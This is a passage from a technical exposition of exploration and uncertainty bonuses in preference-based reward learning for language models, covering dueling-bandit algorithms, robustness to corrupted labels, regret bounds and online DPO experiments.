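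The number of features matters more. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the same formula allows about 94,000 large norms, and testing perpendicular directions one at a time would produce 12,288. Few preference datasets would exhaust that many. In practice, the feature differences may lie mostly in far fewer directions, and then large norms run out sooner, but the lemma doesn't guarantee this.

The lemma bounds the sum of the squared norms, but a regret bound requires the sum of the norms themselves. If no norm exceeds 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds that sum by √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))). With d = 10 and λ = 1, the average norm is therefore at most 0.12 over 10,000 comparisons and 0.015 over a million. If the loss in each round is at most a fixed multiple of the norm of the pair shown, total regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

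That condition is essential because the lemma concerns only the pairs that people compare. A learner that shows the same pair in every round also satisfies the lemma. The norm of that pair shrinks, but every perpendicular direction stays as uncertain as at the start.

Xiong and colleagues extend the argument to data collected in large batches, with the policies fixed during each batch. They divide each batch's contribution to Σ by its size m, so that a whole batch counts as one comparison. The total gain over T batches has the same limit as before, and at least one batch must gain no more than the average. Once T is at least d log T, that average is no more than a constant. The policy used in that batch then falls short of the best by an amount of order √(d/m)/κ, up to logarithms. So the number of policy updates needs to grow only with d, and larger batches improve the accuracy. For companies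 that retrain once a week, this is a better fit than a theory in which the policy changes after every label.

### When each response has its own feature

One-hot features, as when people rank a fixed list of responses to one prompt, make it easiest to see which comparisons are informative. The sum of z zᵀ is then the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, which has a point for each response and a line for each comparison. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that involve a given response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between a given pair.

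If each line is replaced with a one-ohm resistor and λ is negligible, the squared norm of the difference between two responses is the effective resistance between their points, which is the voltage needed to push one ampere from one to the other. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) sets out the rules for such networks. Resistances in series add, so uncertainty accumulates along a chain of comparisons. For resistors in parallel, the inverses of the resistances add, so repeating a comparison lowers the resistance. Adding a resistor anywhere never increases the resistance between any two points, so a new comparison can't increase the norm for any pair. The λI term in Σ acts like a resistor of 1/λ ohms from each response to one extra shared point, which keeps every resistance finite.

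Suppose people have compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, and λ = 1. Each response has appeared 100 times, so a bonus based on visit counts would treat all four alike. But the norm is 0.10 for A against B and 1.00 for A against C. Comparing A with B again increases log det Σ by 0.01, while comparing A with C increases it by 0.70. A single comparison of A with C also reduces the norm for B against D from 1.00 to 0.71, although it involves neither B nor D, because it links the two pairs and the 200 earlier comparisons already measured B relative to A and D relative to C.

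Comparing every response about equally often can still leave some reward differences poorly known. Suppose there are 101 responses and 100 comparisons, and λ is negligible. If the comparisons form a chain, every response appears twice except the two ends, which appear once, but the ends are 100 ohms apart, with a norm of 10. If people instead compare one hub response once with each of the others, the hub appears 100 times and every other response once, but no two responses are more than 2 ohms apart, so no norm exceeds about 1.41.

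Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the errors in fitted rewards grow with the resistance. In their setting, people compare every linked pair k times, and the learner estimates exp(reward) for all responses, up to a common factor. When k is large, their method has a relative error of order √(resistance/k), and they show that no method can do much better on any graph. For a chain of n responses, their bound grows like √n, while an earlier one grew like n². Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, because the upper bound also contains a factor of exp(R) (148 when R = 5), where R is the largest reward difference.

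Their method is a form of least squares that needs many labels on each pair. Chen proved a similar result for maximum-likelihood fitting, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) extended it to almost any graph that is well connected overall. For n responses with a bounded range of rewards, the error is bounded for every pair at once by a term of order √(resistance × log n) plus a term of order (log n)²/g, where g is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The gap is small if the graph has a bottleneck.

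The extra term matters because the norm alone can understate the error. Han and colleagues consider two responses, A and B. People compare each of them L times with each of n − 2 other responses, but never compare A with B. As n grows, the resistance between A and B, 2/((n − 2)L), goes to zero, but the extra term, which is of order (log n)²/L, does not. One can calculate the error directly in the extreme case where L = 1 and there is no penalty on the weights. A third response that beats both A and B, or loses to both, has no effect on the fitted difference between them. One that beats only one of them gets a fitted reward halfway between A and B. As n grows, the fitted difference between A and B therefore approaches twice the true difference.

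The bias arises because every extra response adds another unknown reward to fit. It is negligible in a linear model with few features and many labels. When there are almost as many weights as labels, the factor of √d in the confidence radius is needed, even though it looks excessive for a single pair.

A language model seldom writes the same long response twice, so an actual comparison graph would consist mostly of isolated pairs. Shared features connect these pairs, so a comparison for one prompt can reduce the uncertainty about responses to another.

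### Near-certain outcomes

The matrix Σ counts every comparison equally, but people's choices carry less information when the outcome is nearly certain. If the better response wins with probability p, the slope of the logistic function at that reward difference is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the label. Weighting each comparison by its slope, as Li and colleagues do, gives a more accurate record of what the labels have taught. The result is the Hessian-weighted matrix

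H = λI + the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over past comparisons.

The name comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood. For one-hot features, H corresponds to giving each comparison a resistance of 1/(p(1 − p)) ohms instead of 1 ohm. Chen's theorem uses these resistances.

Evenly matched responses have p(1 − p) = 0.25. At p = 0.99 the value is 0.0099, so about 25 such labels provide as much information as one label on an even pair. In an untested direction with λ = 1 and a feature difference of length 1, log det Σ grows by 0.69 for either pair, while log det H grows by 0.22 for the even pair and 0.01 for the lopsided one. After 100 comparisons with p = 0.99, the norm from Σ is 0.10, so a bonus based on Σ would treat the direction as well explored, but the norm from H is still 0.71.

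The size of the weight matters even when the learner already knows which response in a pair is better. In other pairs, the same feature may have to be weighed against another, and the best policy under the KL-penalised objective depends on how much better a response is.

Pairs with even odds are not always the most informative. A pair with nearly identical features has p close to 0.5, but its feature difference z is so small that the label gives almost no information about the weights. If a learner can choose how far apart two responses are along one direction, the information about the weight in that direction is proportional to u² σ′(u), where u is the reward difference. It is greatest at about u = 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

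Intermediate responses can help when the rewards of two responses are very far apart. Suppose the rewards differ by 10 and 10,000 labels are available. Direct comparisons would probably all favour the better response, which puts no upper limit on the difference. If nine other responses divide the gap into steps of 1, then 1,000 labels on each step estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.23. In line with this, Chen's bound depends on the largest reward difference between responses that people compared, not on the largest difference overall.

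H can't be computed directly because p depends on the unknown θ*. Substituting the fitted weights is risky, because a bad early fit can make a pair look lopsided when it isn't, and the algorithm will then avoid the comparison that would correct the fit. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) uses a cautious substitute. For each comparison, it adds the confidence radius times the norm to the size of the estimated reward difference, then uses the slope at this largest plausible difference, or κ if κ is larger. Comparisons therefore never count for more than they should, and they count for more as the estimates improve.

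This replaces the factor of 1/κ in the leading term of their regret bound with B^1.5, where B is the upper limit on the length of θ*. For B = 5 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the factor falls from 22,028 to 11. However, the new bound also has a term of order d²B²/κ², which doesn't grow with T but is so large that, for B = 5 and d = 10, the new bound beats the old one only after about 30 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The information calculation above is a stronger reason to use H in practice than this theorem is.

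### Wrong labels do most harm where data is scarce

An exploration bonus steers collection towards the comparisons whose labels change the estimate most, so a false label in one of them also does the most harm. For example, consider a direction with no earlier comparisons, where the feature difference has length 1 and the weight is fitted with a penalty of half its square. One label moves the weight from 0 to 0.40, and flipping that label moves it to −0.40. If people have already made 100 comparisons in the same direction and the results are evenly split, flipping one label moves the weight by only 0.04.

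Di and colleagues study an adversary who sees both the pair and the person's true choice, and who can flip up to F labels in total. Their remedy is to give each comparison a weight in the likelihood,

w = min(1, α/norm),

where the norm is that of the pair just before the comparison and α is a chosen threshold. Comparisons with norms below α keep their full weight. Above α, the weight falls in proportion to the norm. The algorithm also multiplies each z zᵀ in the covariance matrix by w (and by κ), so a comparison that counts for less in the fit also reduces the uncertainty by less.

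A flipped label changes the gradient of the log-likelihood by z, which can widen the confidence radius by up to the norm of z. With the weight, each flip widens the radius by at most α, so F flips widen it by at most αF. Di and colleagues set α = √d/(F√κ), so αF is √(d/κ). The radius already includes a term of about that size for ordinary label noise, so the flips don't change its order.

The algorithm has no way to identify false labels, so it also gives less weight to honest labels in new directions. With α = 0.1, λ = 1 and κ left out of the matrix for simplicity, ten comparisons of length 1 in a new direction reduce the norm to 0.67, compared with 0.30 without weights. Reaching a norm of 0.1 takes about 180 comparisons instead of 99.

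Corruption adds a term of order dF/κ to the d√T/κ in the regret bound. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general, although their worst case uses a choice model whose slope, unlike the logistic function's, is κ everywhere. In their version with local slopes, the corruption term still contains 1/κ because the adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided pairs, where the low curvature does little to limit their effect.

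The learner must also decide in advance how many flips to tolerate. If the true number stays below this tolerance, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of F. If it goes above, the only guarantee is regret proportional to T. A tolerance of order √T, or about 100 flips (1%) for 10,000 comparisons, leaves the bound's growth rate unchanged. The method suits a limited attack better than a labelling team that makes mistakes at a steady rate, because steady mistakes make F grow in proportion to T. In simulations with several kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than earlier algorithms for choosing between pairs.

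Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a milder and more common problem. Labels come from m sources, such as annotators and reward models, and each source differs somewhat from an ideal labeller. They assume that each source's choice probabilities deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over T rounds. They construct a case in which an optimistic learner that ignores the deviations has regret of order ω√T, because the deviations bias its fit and optimism leads it to act on that bias for many rounds. An algorithm with similar weights has regret of order √(T/m) + ω, and no algorithm can do substantially better. For T = 10,000, m = 4 and ω = 10, the two expressions equal 1,000 and 60. Adding more sources reduces the random noise but not a bias that they all share.

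### When the reward is not linear in the features

The elliptical potential lemma is a fact about vectors, so it holds whatever the true reward is. But if the reward isn't linear in φ, a small norm no longer guarantees a small error.

Suppose again that readers like detail in correct answers and dislike it in wrong ones, so that one unit of detail raises the reward by 1 for a correct answer and lowers it by 1 for a wrong one. Detail is the only feature. After 1,000 comparisons that differ by 1 in detail, half between correct answers and half between wrong ones, people will have chosen the more detailed response about half the time. The fitted weight is close to 0 and the norm is 0.03. The model predicts even odds for every such pair, although the true chance that the more detailed response wins is 73% for correct answers and 27% for wrong ones. More comparisons of this kind shrink the bonus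 without reducing the error. In Shi and colleagues' terms, the labels deviate from the best linear model by 0.23 in every round, so the total deviation ω and their regret bound both grow in proportion to T. Down-weighting uncertain comparisons doesn't help, because these comparisons no longer look uncertain.

The definition of uncertainty can be extended to rewards from a known class of non-linear functions. Any two functions in the class replace the two candidate weight vectors in the ratio behind the norm, and the uncertainty is again the largest ratio. The eluder dimension then replaces d. Roughly, it measures how many comparisons in a row a learner can still predict badly after fitting all the earlier ones. Xiong and colleagues note that their analysis carries over to classes with a small eluder dimension. Shi and colleagues similarly define their bonus as the largest disagreement between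 the fitted model and any function that remains plausible.

Shi and colleagues also use the squared ratio to decide which past comparisons to keep. Their algorithm keeps each one with a probability proportional to the squared ratio, capped at 1, and gives the kept comparisons more weight to make up for the discarded ones. It discards most of the comparisons in well-covered directions and still gets nearly the same confidence set.

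The general definition has no closed form, so an algorithm has to search the class for the functions whose predictions differ most. The definition also becomes less useful as the class grows. If the class can assign an unrelated reward to every response, past comparisons don't constrain the reward of a new response, and all new responses look equally uncertain.

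## How the bonus decides which two responses to compare

The norm of a pair measures how informative a comparison would be, but not how good the responses are. An algorithm designed to minimize regret therefore has to combine the norm with the estimated rewards. One family of algorithms uses this combination to pick two responses from a list of candidates, while another uses it to pick two policies and compares a response from each.

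The list algorithms come from research on contextual dueling bandits. In each round, the learner sees K options described by feature vectors, picks two and observes which one wins. For a language model, the options could be K generated responses to one prompt. Regret is usually measured as the average shortfall of the two responses relative to the best one on the list. If the best response has a reward of 1 and the learner picks responses with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the regret for that round is 0.4. Regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best. The learner can achieve this by comparing the best response with itself, but that comparison gives it no new information.

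### Comparing the most uncertain of the plausible responses

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair. It starts with enough random comparisons to make the sum of z zᵀ invertible, which does the job of λI. Each later round has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
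2. Keep response a only if θ̂·z + c √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) is positive for every other response b on the list, where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). This discards any response that some other response confidently beats.
3. Among the responses that remain, show the pair with the largest norm.
4. Record the label and add z zᵀ to Σ.

This example adds a third feature, brevity, to politeness and accuracy. People have again compared ten pairs of responses that differed by 1 in politeness and in nothing else. The fitted weight is 1 for politeness and 0 for the two untested features. The example uses λ = 1, c = 1 and a list of four responses.

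| Response | Politeness, accuracy, brevity | Estimated reward | Norm of difference from A | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 0.3, 0.8, 0 | 0.3 | 0.83 | yes |
| D | 0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.73 | yes |

B trails A by 1, which is more than the uncertainty of 0.30, so B is ruled out. C and D each trail A by 0.7, which is less than their uncertainty, so either could still be the best. The norm is 0.83 for A against C, 0.73 for A against D and 1.06 for C against D. The algorithm shows C and D because that pair has the largest norm, although the fitted model rates both well below A.

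The confidence radius strongly affects this choice. With a theoretical value such as c = 20, a response that trails by 1 stays on the list until its norm falls below 0.05, which takes about 400 comparisons along that direction. Until then, the algorithm discards almost nothing and chooses purely by norm.

### Why the regret grows like √T

If the confidence ellipsoid contains θ* in every round, every estimated reward difference is within c times its norm of the true one. The best response then always stays on the list. Its true advantage over any other response is at least zero, so its estimated advantage plus c times the norm is also at least zero.

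Any other response a that stays on the list has passed the test against the best response, so its estimated reward is lower by at most c times the norm of the difference between the two responses. This estimated gap can be off by up to the same amount, so a's true reward is lower by at most 2c times that norm.

Step 3 chose the pair with the largest norm, s_t, and both a and the best response were available to it, so the norm between a and the best response is at most s_t. Each of the two responses shown therefore falls short of the best response by at most 2c s_t, and so does their average.

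With regret bounded by a multiple of the norm of the pair shown, the elliptical potential lemma gives a total of at most

2c √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

Since c is of order √d/κ, the regret bound is of order d√T/κ, up to logarithms. If reward differences are at most 1, a learner that chose badly in every round would lose at most T in total, so the bound is useful only once it drops below T. With ten features, λ = 1 and δ = 5%, that takes about 300,000 rounds.

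Saha and Gopalan also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT). A learner that sees each response's reward plus independent Gumbel noise could produce comparison labels for itself, because the better response has the larger noisy reward with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. Comparisons therefore can't be easier to learn from than these noisy rewards, so an existing lower bound for noisy rewards also applies to comparisons.

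### A smaller radius for short lists

The upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of √d, which comes from the confidence radius. The tighter bound for a single pair could cover every pair, since T lists of K responses contain a limited number of them. However, that bound fails if earlier labels influenced which pairs people compared.

Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, avoids this problem by splitting the data into about log T stages, each with its own dataset and fit. Every round begins at stage 1. At stage s, if some pair on the list has a bonus above 2⁻ˢ, computed from that stage's data, people compare the pair and the algorithm adds the label to the stage's dataset. Otherwise, the algorithm drops every response whose estimated reward is more than 2⁻ˢ below the highest and moves to stage s + 1. Once all the bonuses are below 1/√T, it shows the response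 with the highest estimate and its strongest challenger.

The algorithm assigns a comparison to a stage using the feature differences already in that stage and the labels from earlier stages, but never the stage's own labels. Those labels are therefore independent given the pairs, so the single-pair bound applies and the √d factor in the radius becomes roughly √log(TK). With d = 4,096 features, T = 10,000 rounds and lists of K = 16 responses, that factor drops from 64 to about 3.5. Regret falls to order √(dT log K)/κ, up to further logarithms, which matches the lower bound's dependence on d and T.

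The improvement depends on short lists. If the list contained every response that a language model could produce, log K would be proportional to the length of the response. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point to a lower bound of order d√T when the number of options is exponential in d, and Maximum-Informative-Pair already achieves that rate. (Two of them, Di and Gu, later worked on the algorithm for flipped labels.)

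The single-pair bound also requires a very long initial phase of random comparisons. With d = 10, δ = 5% and feature vectors of length at most 1, this phase lasts more than four million rounds even if κ has its largest possible value, 1/4. Saha and Gopalan's simulations were far shorter, and those that varied the list length and the number of features ran for 1,500 rounds. Both algorithms had lower regret than three older ones. Maximum-Informative-Pair often did better than the stagewise algorithm despite its weaker guarantee, but it did worse as the number of features grew, as the theory predicts.

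### Pairing a promising response with an uncertain one

Other algorithms combine reward and uncertainty into one score instead of discarding responses. Di and colleagues compare two such algorithms with Maximum-Informative-Pair.

The challenger rule first picks the response with the highest estimated reward. As the second response, it picks the one that maximises estimated reward plus 2c times the norm of its difference from the first. The COLSTIM algorithm uses a similar rule but adds random noise to the estimates before picking the first response.

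The joint rule picks both responses at once, by maximising

θ̂·φ(x, a) + θ̂·φ(x, b) + c √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

In the example, both rules show A and C. The joint score is 2.13 for A with C, 2.03 for A with D and 1.66 for C with D. Showing A twice would score 2.00, so the bonus is just large enough to favor comparing two different responses.

A similar argument bounds the regret of each rule. For the joint rule, the chosen pair must score at least as high as the best response paired with either member of the chosen pair. Combining these two inequalities gives an average shortfall of at most c s_t, half the bound for Maximum-Informative-Pair. For the challenger rule, the bound is 1.5c s_t. Both rules therefore also have regret of order d√T/κ. They tend to choose pairs with smaller norms than Maximum-Informative-Pair does.

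Di and colleagues tested the rules in simulations with five features, 32 options and 4,000 rounds, averaging over 128 runs and tuning every algorithm's confidence radius. The joint rule and COLSTIM had slightly lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair. The researchers suggest this is because Maximum-Informative-Pair selects its pair by uncertainty alone, while the other two also use estimated reward. This result concerns regret, not the accuracy of the final estimate.

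These rules are still the standard points of comparison. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) lists all three algorithms among the four representative ones for linear rewards. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the challenger rule to general reward functions. Its algorithm still chooses the response with the highest estimated reward as the first, and searches jointly for the second response and a plausible reward function.

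The joint rule now has the stronger theoretical support. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses it in an algorithm called GINOP. The bonus is calculated from the set of reward functions that fit the past labels nearly as well as the best one. Each function gives a value for the difference in reward between the two responses, and the bonus is the largest gap between any two of these values. When rewards are linear and the set is an ellipsoid of radius c, the bonus is 2c times the norm. GINOP has a proven regret bound in which 1/κ appears only in a lower-order term.

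The earlier bandit results without κ in the leading term concern choice probabilities, whereas GINOP's regret is in units of reward. A leading term without κ is possible because a successful learner shows two responses that are both close to the best, and so close to each other. Labels on such evenly matched pairs are highly informative relative to the norm of the feature difference. The learner can therefore keep regret low without accurately measuring very large reward differences.

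### Taking the noise in the labels into account

The bounds for the linear algorithms so far assume that every label is as noisy as a coin flip. But the variance of a label is p(1 − p), where p is the better response's chance of winning, so lopsided pairs give less noisy labels. Di and colleagues designed an algorithm, VACDB, whose regret depends on the actual variances. Its bound is of order

(d/κ) √(the sum of p(1 − p) over all rounds) + d/κ²,

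up to logarithms.

VACDB works through layers of increasing precision, much like the stages above, and discards weak responses between layers. Within layer ℓ, it weights each comparison by 2^(−ℓ) divided by the comparison's norm, so that every weighted comparison has norm 2^(−ℓ). It then estimates the total variance of the labels from the squared errors of its predictions, and shrinks the confidence radius if the errors are small. In the lowest layers, where predictions are poor, it assumes the worst-case variance instead. A penalty on the reward model's weights replaces the initial random comparisons. In the simulations above, VACDB had the lowest average regret.

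With logistic choices, however, the benefit is limited because a low-variance label gives little information about the size of the reward difference. If one response has a 99% chance of winning in every comparison and κ is 0.0099, the factor multiplying d√T falls from 101 to 10. If every pair is evenly matched and κ is 1/4, the factor is 2. So VACDB reduces the penalty for lopsided comparisons, but evenly matched ones are still preferable.

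Di and colleagues illustrate the bound with noiseless labels, for which regret would be of order d regardless of the number of rounds. The logistic model approaches this case only as reward differences grow without limit, which sends κ to zero and makes the bound useless. The example makes more sense for other choice models, in which outcomes can become nearly certain while the slope stays away from zero.

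### Asking for a label only when the pair is uncertain

All the algorithms so far collect a label in every round. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treat the number of labels as a separate quantity to minimise, alongside regret. Their algorithm, active proximal policy optimisation (APPO), draws a baseline response b uniformly at random from the available responses. For every other response, it computes the estimated advantage over b plus c times the norm of the difference, capped at 2. It then selects the response a with the highest total.

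If the norm of this pair is at most a threshold Γ, the algorithm shows a and b without asking which is better, and changes nothing. If the norm is larger, it redraws the first response from its current policy, asks for a label, and updates Σ. It also multiplies the policy's probability for each response by exp(η × the response's optimistic advantage), where η is a small step size. Regret counts only the first response's shortfall, on the grounds that a user offered several responses will take the one they prefer.

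The theory assumes that, for any prompt, every suboptimal response is worse than the best one by at least a gap Δ. In a round without a label, a falls short of the best response by at most 2cΓ, because the estimate is optimistic. If Γ is less than Δ/(2c), this shortfall is less than Δ, so it must be zero. Rounds without labels then add nothing to the total shortfall, however many there are.

Since c is of order √d/κ, the threshold is of order κΔ/√d. The elliptical potential lemma limits the number of rounds in which a norm can exceed this threshold, so the total number of labels is about d²/Δ², ignoring κ. Regret accumulates only in those rounds, at the usual rate of d times the square root of their number, which gives d²/Δ. Neither the number of labels nor the regret grows with T. With ten features, λ = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the version of the lemma quoted earlier allows at most about 13,900 large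 norms.

This simple count is valid only if people label the same pair whose norm exceeded the threshold. In the published pseudocode, the redrawn response may be much closer to b, in which case the label reduces the uncertainty by less than the count assumes.

A more practical difficulty is that Δ must be known before the algorithm runs. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values. For language models Δ is probably tiny, because for many prompts a slight rewording of the best response is almost as good. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of labels by 100, and if two different responses can be arbitrarily close in reward, the guarantee no longer holds.

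The threshold is still a sensible rule when labels are expensive and prompts are plentiful. Ji and colleagues adapted it to DPO by training on the model's predicted label whenever the model was confident. This version matched ordinary DPO with about half as many human labels, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

### One policy to exploit and another to explore

An algorithm can change the probability of generating responses instead of scoring the responses on a list. Xiong and colleagues do this with the two policies described earlier. The main policy, π₁, is the best policy for the fitted reward and has no bonus. The second policy, π₂, moves away from π₁ in the most uncertain direction.

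For a policy π, let φ̄(x, π) be the average feature vector of its responses to prompt x. The second policy maximises the norm of φ̄(x, π₂) − φ̄(x, π₁), averaged over the prompts in the batch, subject to the constraint

β KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) ≤ c × (the same average norm).

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main policy, and the right side is the uncertainty gained. The main policy always satisfies the constraint because it makes both sides zero.

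The constraint keeps only the policies that could still be optimal, just as step 2 of Maximum-Informative-Pair does for responses. Since π₁ is the best policy for the fitted reward, any other policy π has a lower estimated value, and the difference is exactly β KL(π ‖ π₁). The error in this estimate is at most c times the norm of the difference in the two policies' average features. If β KL(π ‖ π₁) exceeds that amount, π is certainly worse than π₁, and the constraint excludes it. Of the remaining policies, the second policy is the one whose difference from π₁ is most uncertain.

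For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the main policy gives the second one a probability of 10%, and β = 0.1. Let u be c times the norm of the difference between the two responses. If u = 0.2, the second policy can raise the probability of the second response up to 82%. If more data reduces u to 0.05, this limit falls to about 22%. Above u = 0.26, the constraint has no effect, and the second policy produces only the second response. With c = 20, the algorithm would need about 6,000 comparisons of these two responses before the constraint had any effect, so the choice of c again determines how the algorithm behaves.

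The algorithm maximises the norm of an average, so it favours a second policy that shifts all its responses the same way, for example towards greater accuracy. Comparing individual responses from the two policies then reduces uncertainty at least as much as comparing their averages would.

### How much data the two policies need

This algorithm's main guarantee is that about d²/(κ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithms, are enough to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. It collects them in roughly d log d batches of d/(κ²ε²) each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 is about 260,000 comparisons if reward differences never exceed 1 and 230 million if they can reach 5.

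The proof has the same structure as the one for lists. With high probability, the best policy π* always satisfies the constraint. Among the policies that satisfy it, π₂ is the farthest from π₁ in the norm, so π* is no farther from π₁ than π₂ is. The shortfall of the main policy π₁ is therefore at most c times the norm between π₁ and π₂, the policies that supplied the comparisons. By the earlier argument about large batches, at least one batch then has a good main policy. The theorem doesn't identify which batch, and the algorithm uses a validation set to choose among the main policies from all rounds.

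The result requires no assumption about old data. But if a company already has comparisons that cover the difference between the best policy, π*, and the reference policy, π_ref, well, Xiong and colleagues show that the second policy can simply be π_ref, with no need to calculate uncertainty. The main policy's shortfall then has two parts. One shrinks as the batch size grows, and the other equals c times the norm of the difference between the average features of π* and π_ref, measured with old and new data together. As the main policy approaches π*, its comparisons with π_ref cover this difference increasingly well.

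Their condition requires the old dataset to be about as large as the new one, as it was for Llama 2, whose developers collected 1.4 million new comparisons. If old data are poor, nothing in this version directs collection towards the missing direction. (Some later algorithms let the comparison policy move with the main one instead of keeping it fixed.)

Xiong and colleagues also analyse the case in which both policies change after every label. The regret of the main policy is then of order d√T/κ, and so is the average regret of the two policies. The second bound holds because the constraint prevents the exploratory policy's value from falling below the main policy's by more than 2c times the norm of the difference in their average features.

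### The experiments replaced the norm with heuristics

In a language model whose features change during training, the norm has no exact formula, and Xiong and colleagues did not compute it in their experiments. They looked instead for a second policy that differed from the main one but stayed fairly close. The options they describe include an earlier or later checkpoint of the same model, as in early work on Claude, and a different sampling temperature, as for Llama 2. (The temperature controls how random the responses are.)

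Another option is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the main policy and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8. Best-of-n therefore limits the distance from the main policy, but it selects for high estimated reward rather than uncertainty. It will tend to pass over a response with an average score, even if the reward model's estimate for that kind of response is very uncertain.

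The first experiment, from 2023, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations. A 13-billion-parameter reward model simulated the labeller and also scored the results. Ordinary DPO trained on a fixed set of 77,000 comparisons. The online version started with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, using the reference policy as the second policy.

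| Method | New labels during training? | Average reward on test prompts | Average reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | no | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| DPO in several steps, with a learned reward model supplying labels | no | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Online DPO | yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts. It preferred the online model's response in 42 cases and the offline DPO model's in 13, and called 45 ties. Online collection therefore clearly beat offline DPO with the same number of labels. But the multi-step method achieved 85% of the improvement in reward without any new labels, by generating responses and labelling them with a reward model trained on the fixed data. The online model's average response also grew from 161 to 263 tokens (words or parts of words) over the three rounds, compared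 with 241 for the offline DPO model. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this growth may explain some of the gain.

The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and best-of-8 as the exploratory policy. After three rounds, the model won 30% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4 on a standard benchmark, or 24% after correcting for response length. It beat an offline DPO model and a model trained only on its own highest-scoring responses. A better reward model and a better set of prompts later raised the length-corrected win rate to 35%.

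Neither experiment tests the exploration bonus. The first used no bonus, and the second did not include a comparison with an online run that drew both responses from the main policy. Together they support collecting fresh comparisons during training. This fits the theory, but it would also fit the view that the policy's own randomness explores enough.

### A list or a second policy

Choosing a pair from a list takes little compute once the responses exist. The norm for every pair can be calculated from the products φ(x, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x, b), so most of the work is multiplying Σ⁻¹ by each feature vector. For 16 responses and 4,096 features, this takes about 270 million multiplications. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations to generate a single token, so most of the extra compute goes into generating the 14 responses that people never see.

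A second policy takes much more work, because someone has to train it, in principle again for every batch. The training objective also contains a norm of averages over many responses, which standard reinforcement learning methods can't treat as a separate reward for each response. These difficulties are a good practical reason to use the heuristics, even where a formula for the norm exists.

A list of candidates can contain only responses that the current policy generates. Suppose one kind of response turns up once in 10,000 draws. Over 1,000 prompts, going from two draws per prompt to 16 raises the chance that it appears at least once from 18% to 80%. If it appears and has a large norm, the algorithm is likely to select it. A longer list doesn't help much if the probability is one in a billion. A second policy could in principle make such a response common, but the response would first have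 to be found, and the KL constraint discourages very rare responses unless the uncertainty is large.

The best rule also depends on who reads the responses. If a chat service shows both responses to its customers, the joint rule and the constrained second policy are the natural choices, because their guarantees cover the average of the two. APPO's guarantee covers only the first response, and the second is random. Customers may accept a random second response if they can take the better of the two, but not if they have to read both.

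With paid annotators, the quality of the two responses matters less, so a pair like C and D in the example is acceptable. Discarding responses already known to be poor is still useful, because labels are wasted on weights that only affect how those responses rank against each other. Those weights may matter for later prompts, however, so a learner that sees a wide variety of prompts should discard the responses from the current list but keep their features available for testing.

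## Exploring when responses are sequences of actions in an unknown environment

So far, each response has counted as one action, and the learner could show people any response it had generated. A robot instead produces a trajectory τ. At each of H steps, it takes an action and the environment moves to a new state. People compare two trajectories, for example as video clips. The reward can still be linear if a feature vector φ(τ) describes the whole trajectory, usually as the sum of φ(s, a) over its states s and actions a. With z = φ(τ) − φ(τ′), the fitting procedure, Σ and the norm are the same as before.

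When responses are sequences of actions, the learner can't choose an arbitrary trajectory to show a labeller. It can only choose a policy π and observe the trajectories it produces, so it has to plan with φ(π), the policy's average feature vector. This average depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner may not know.

Suppose a robot can take a short cut that saves a minute, worth 1 unit of reward, but breaks a vase with probability p, which reduces the reward by 5. The short cut is worthwhile only if p is below 20%. The robot can learn the two reward values from comparisons between finished trajectories, but it can learn p only by trying the short cut, which requires no labeller. If its estimate of p is off by 0.1, its estimate of the value of taking the short cut is off by 0.5, however many labels it has.

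This second uncertainty doesn't arise when a language model answers a single prompt, because each new token only extends the text. It arises when people or tools respond during the interaction.

### One bonus for rewards and one for transitions

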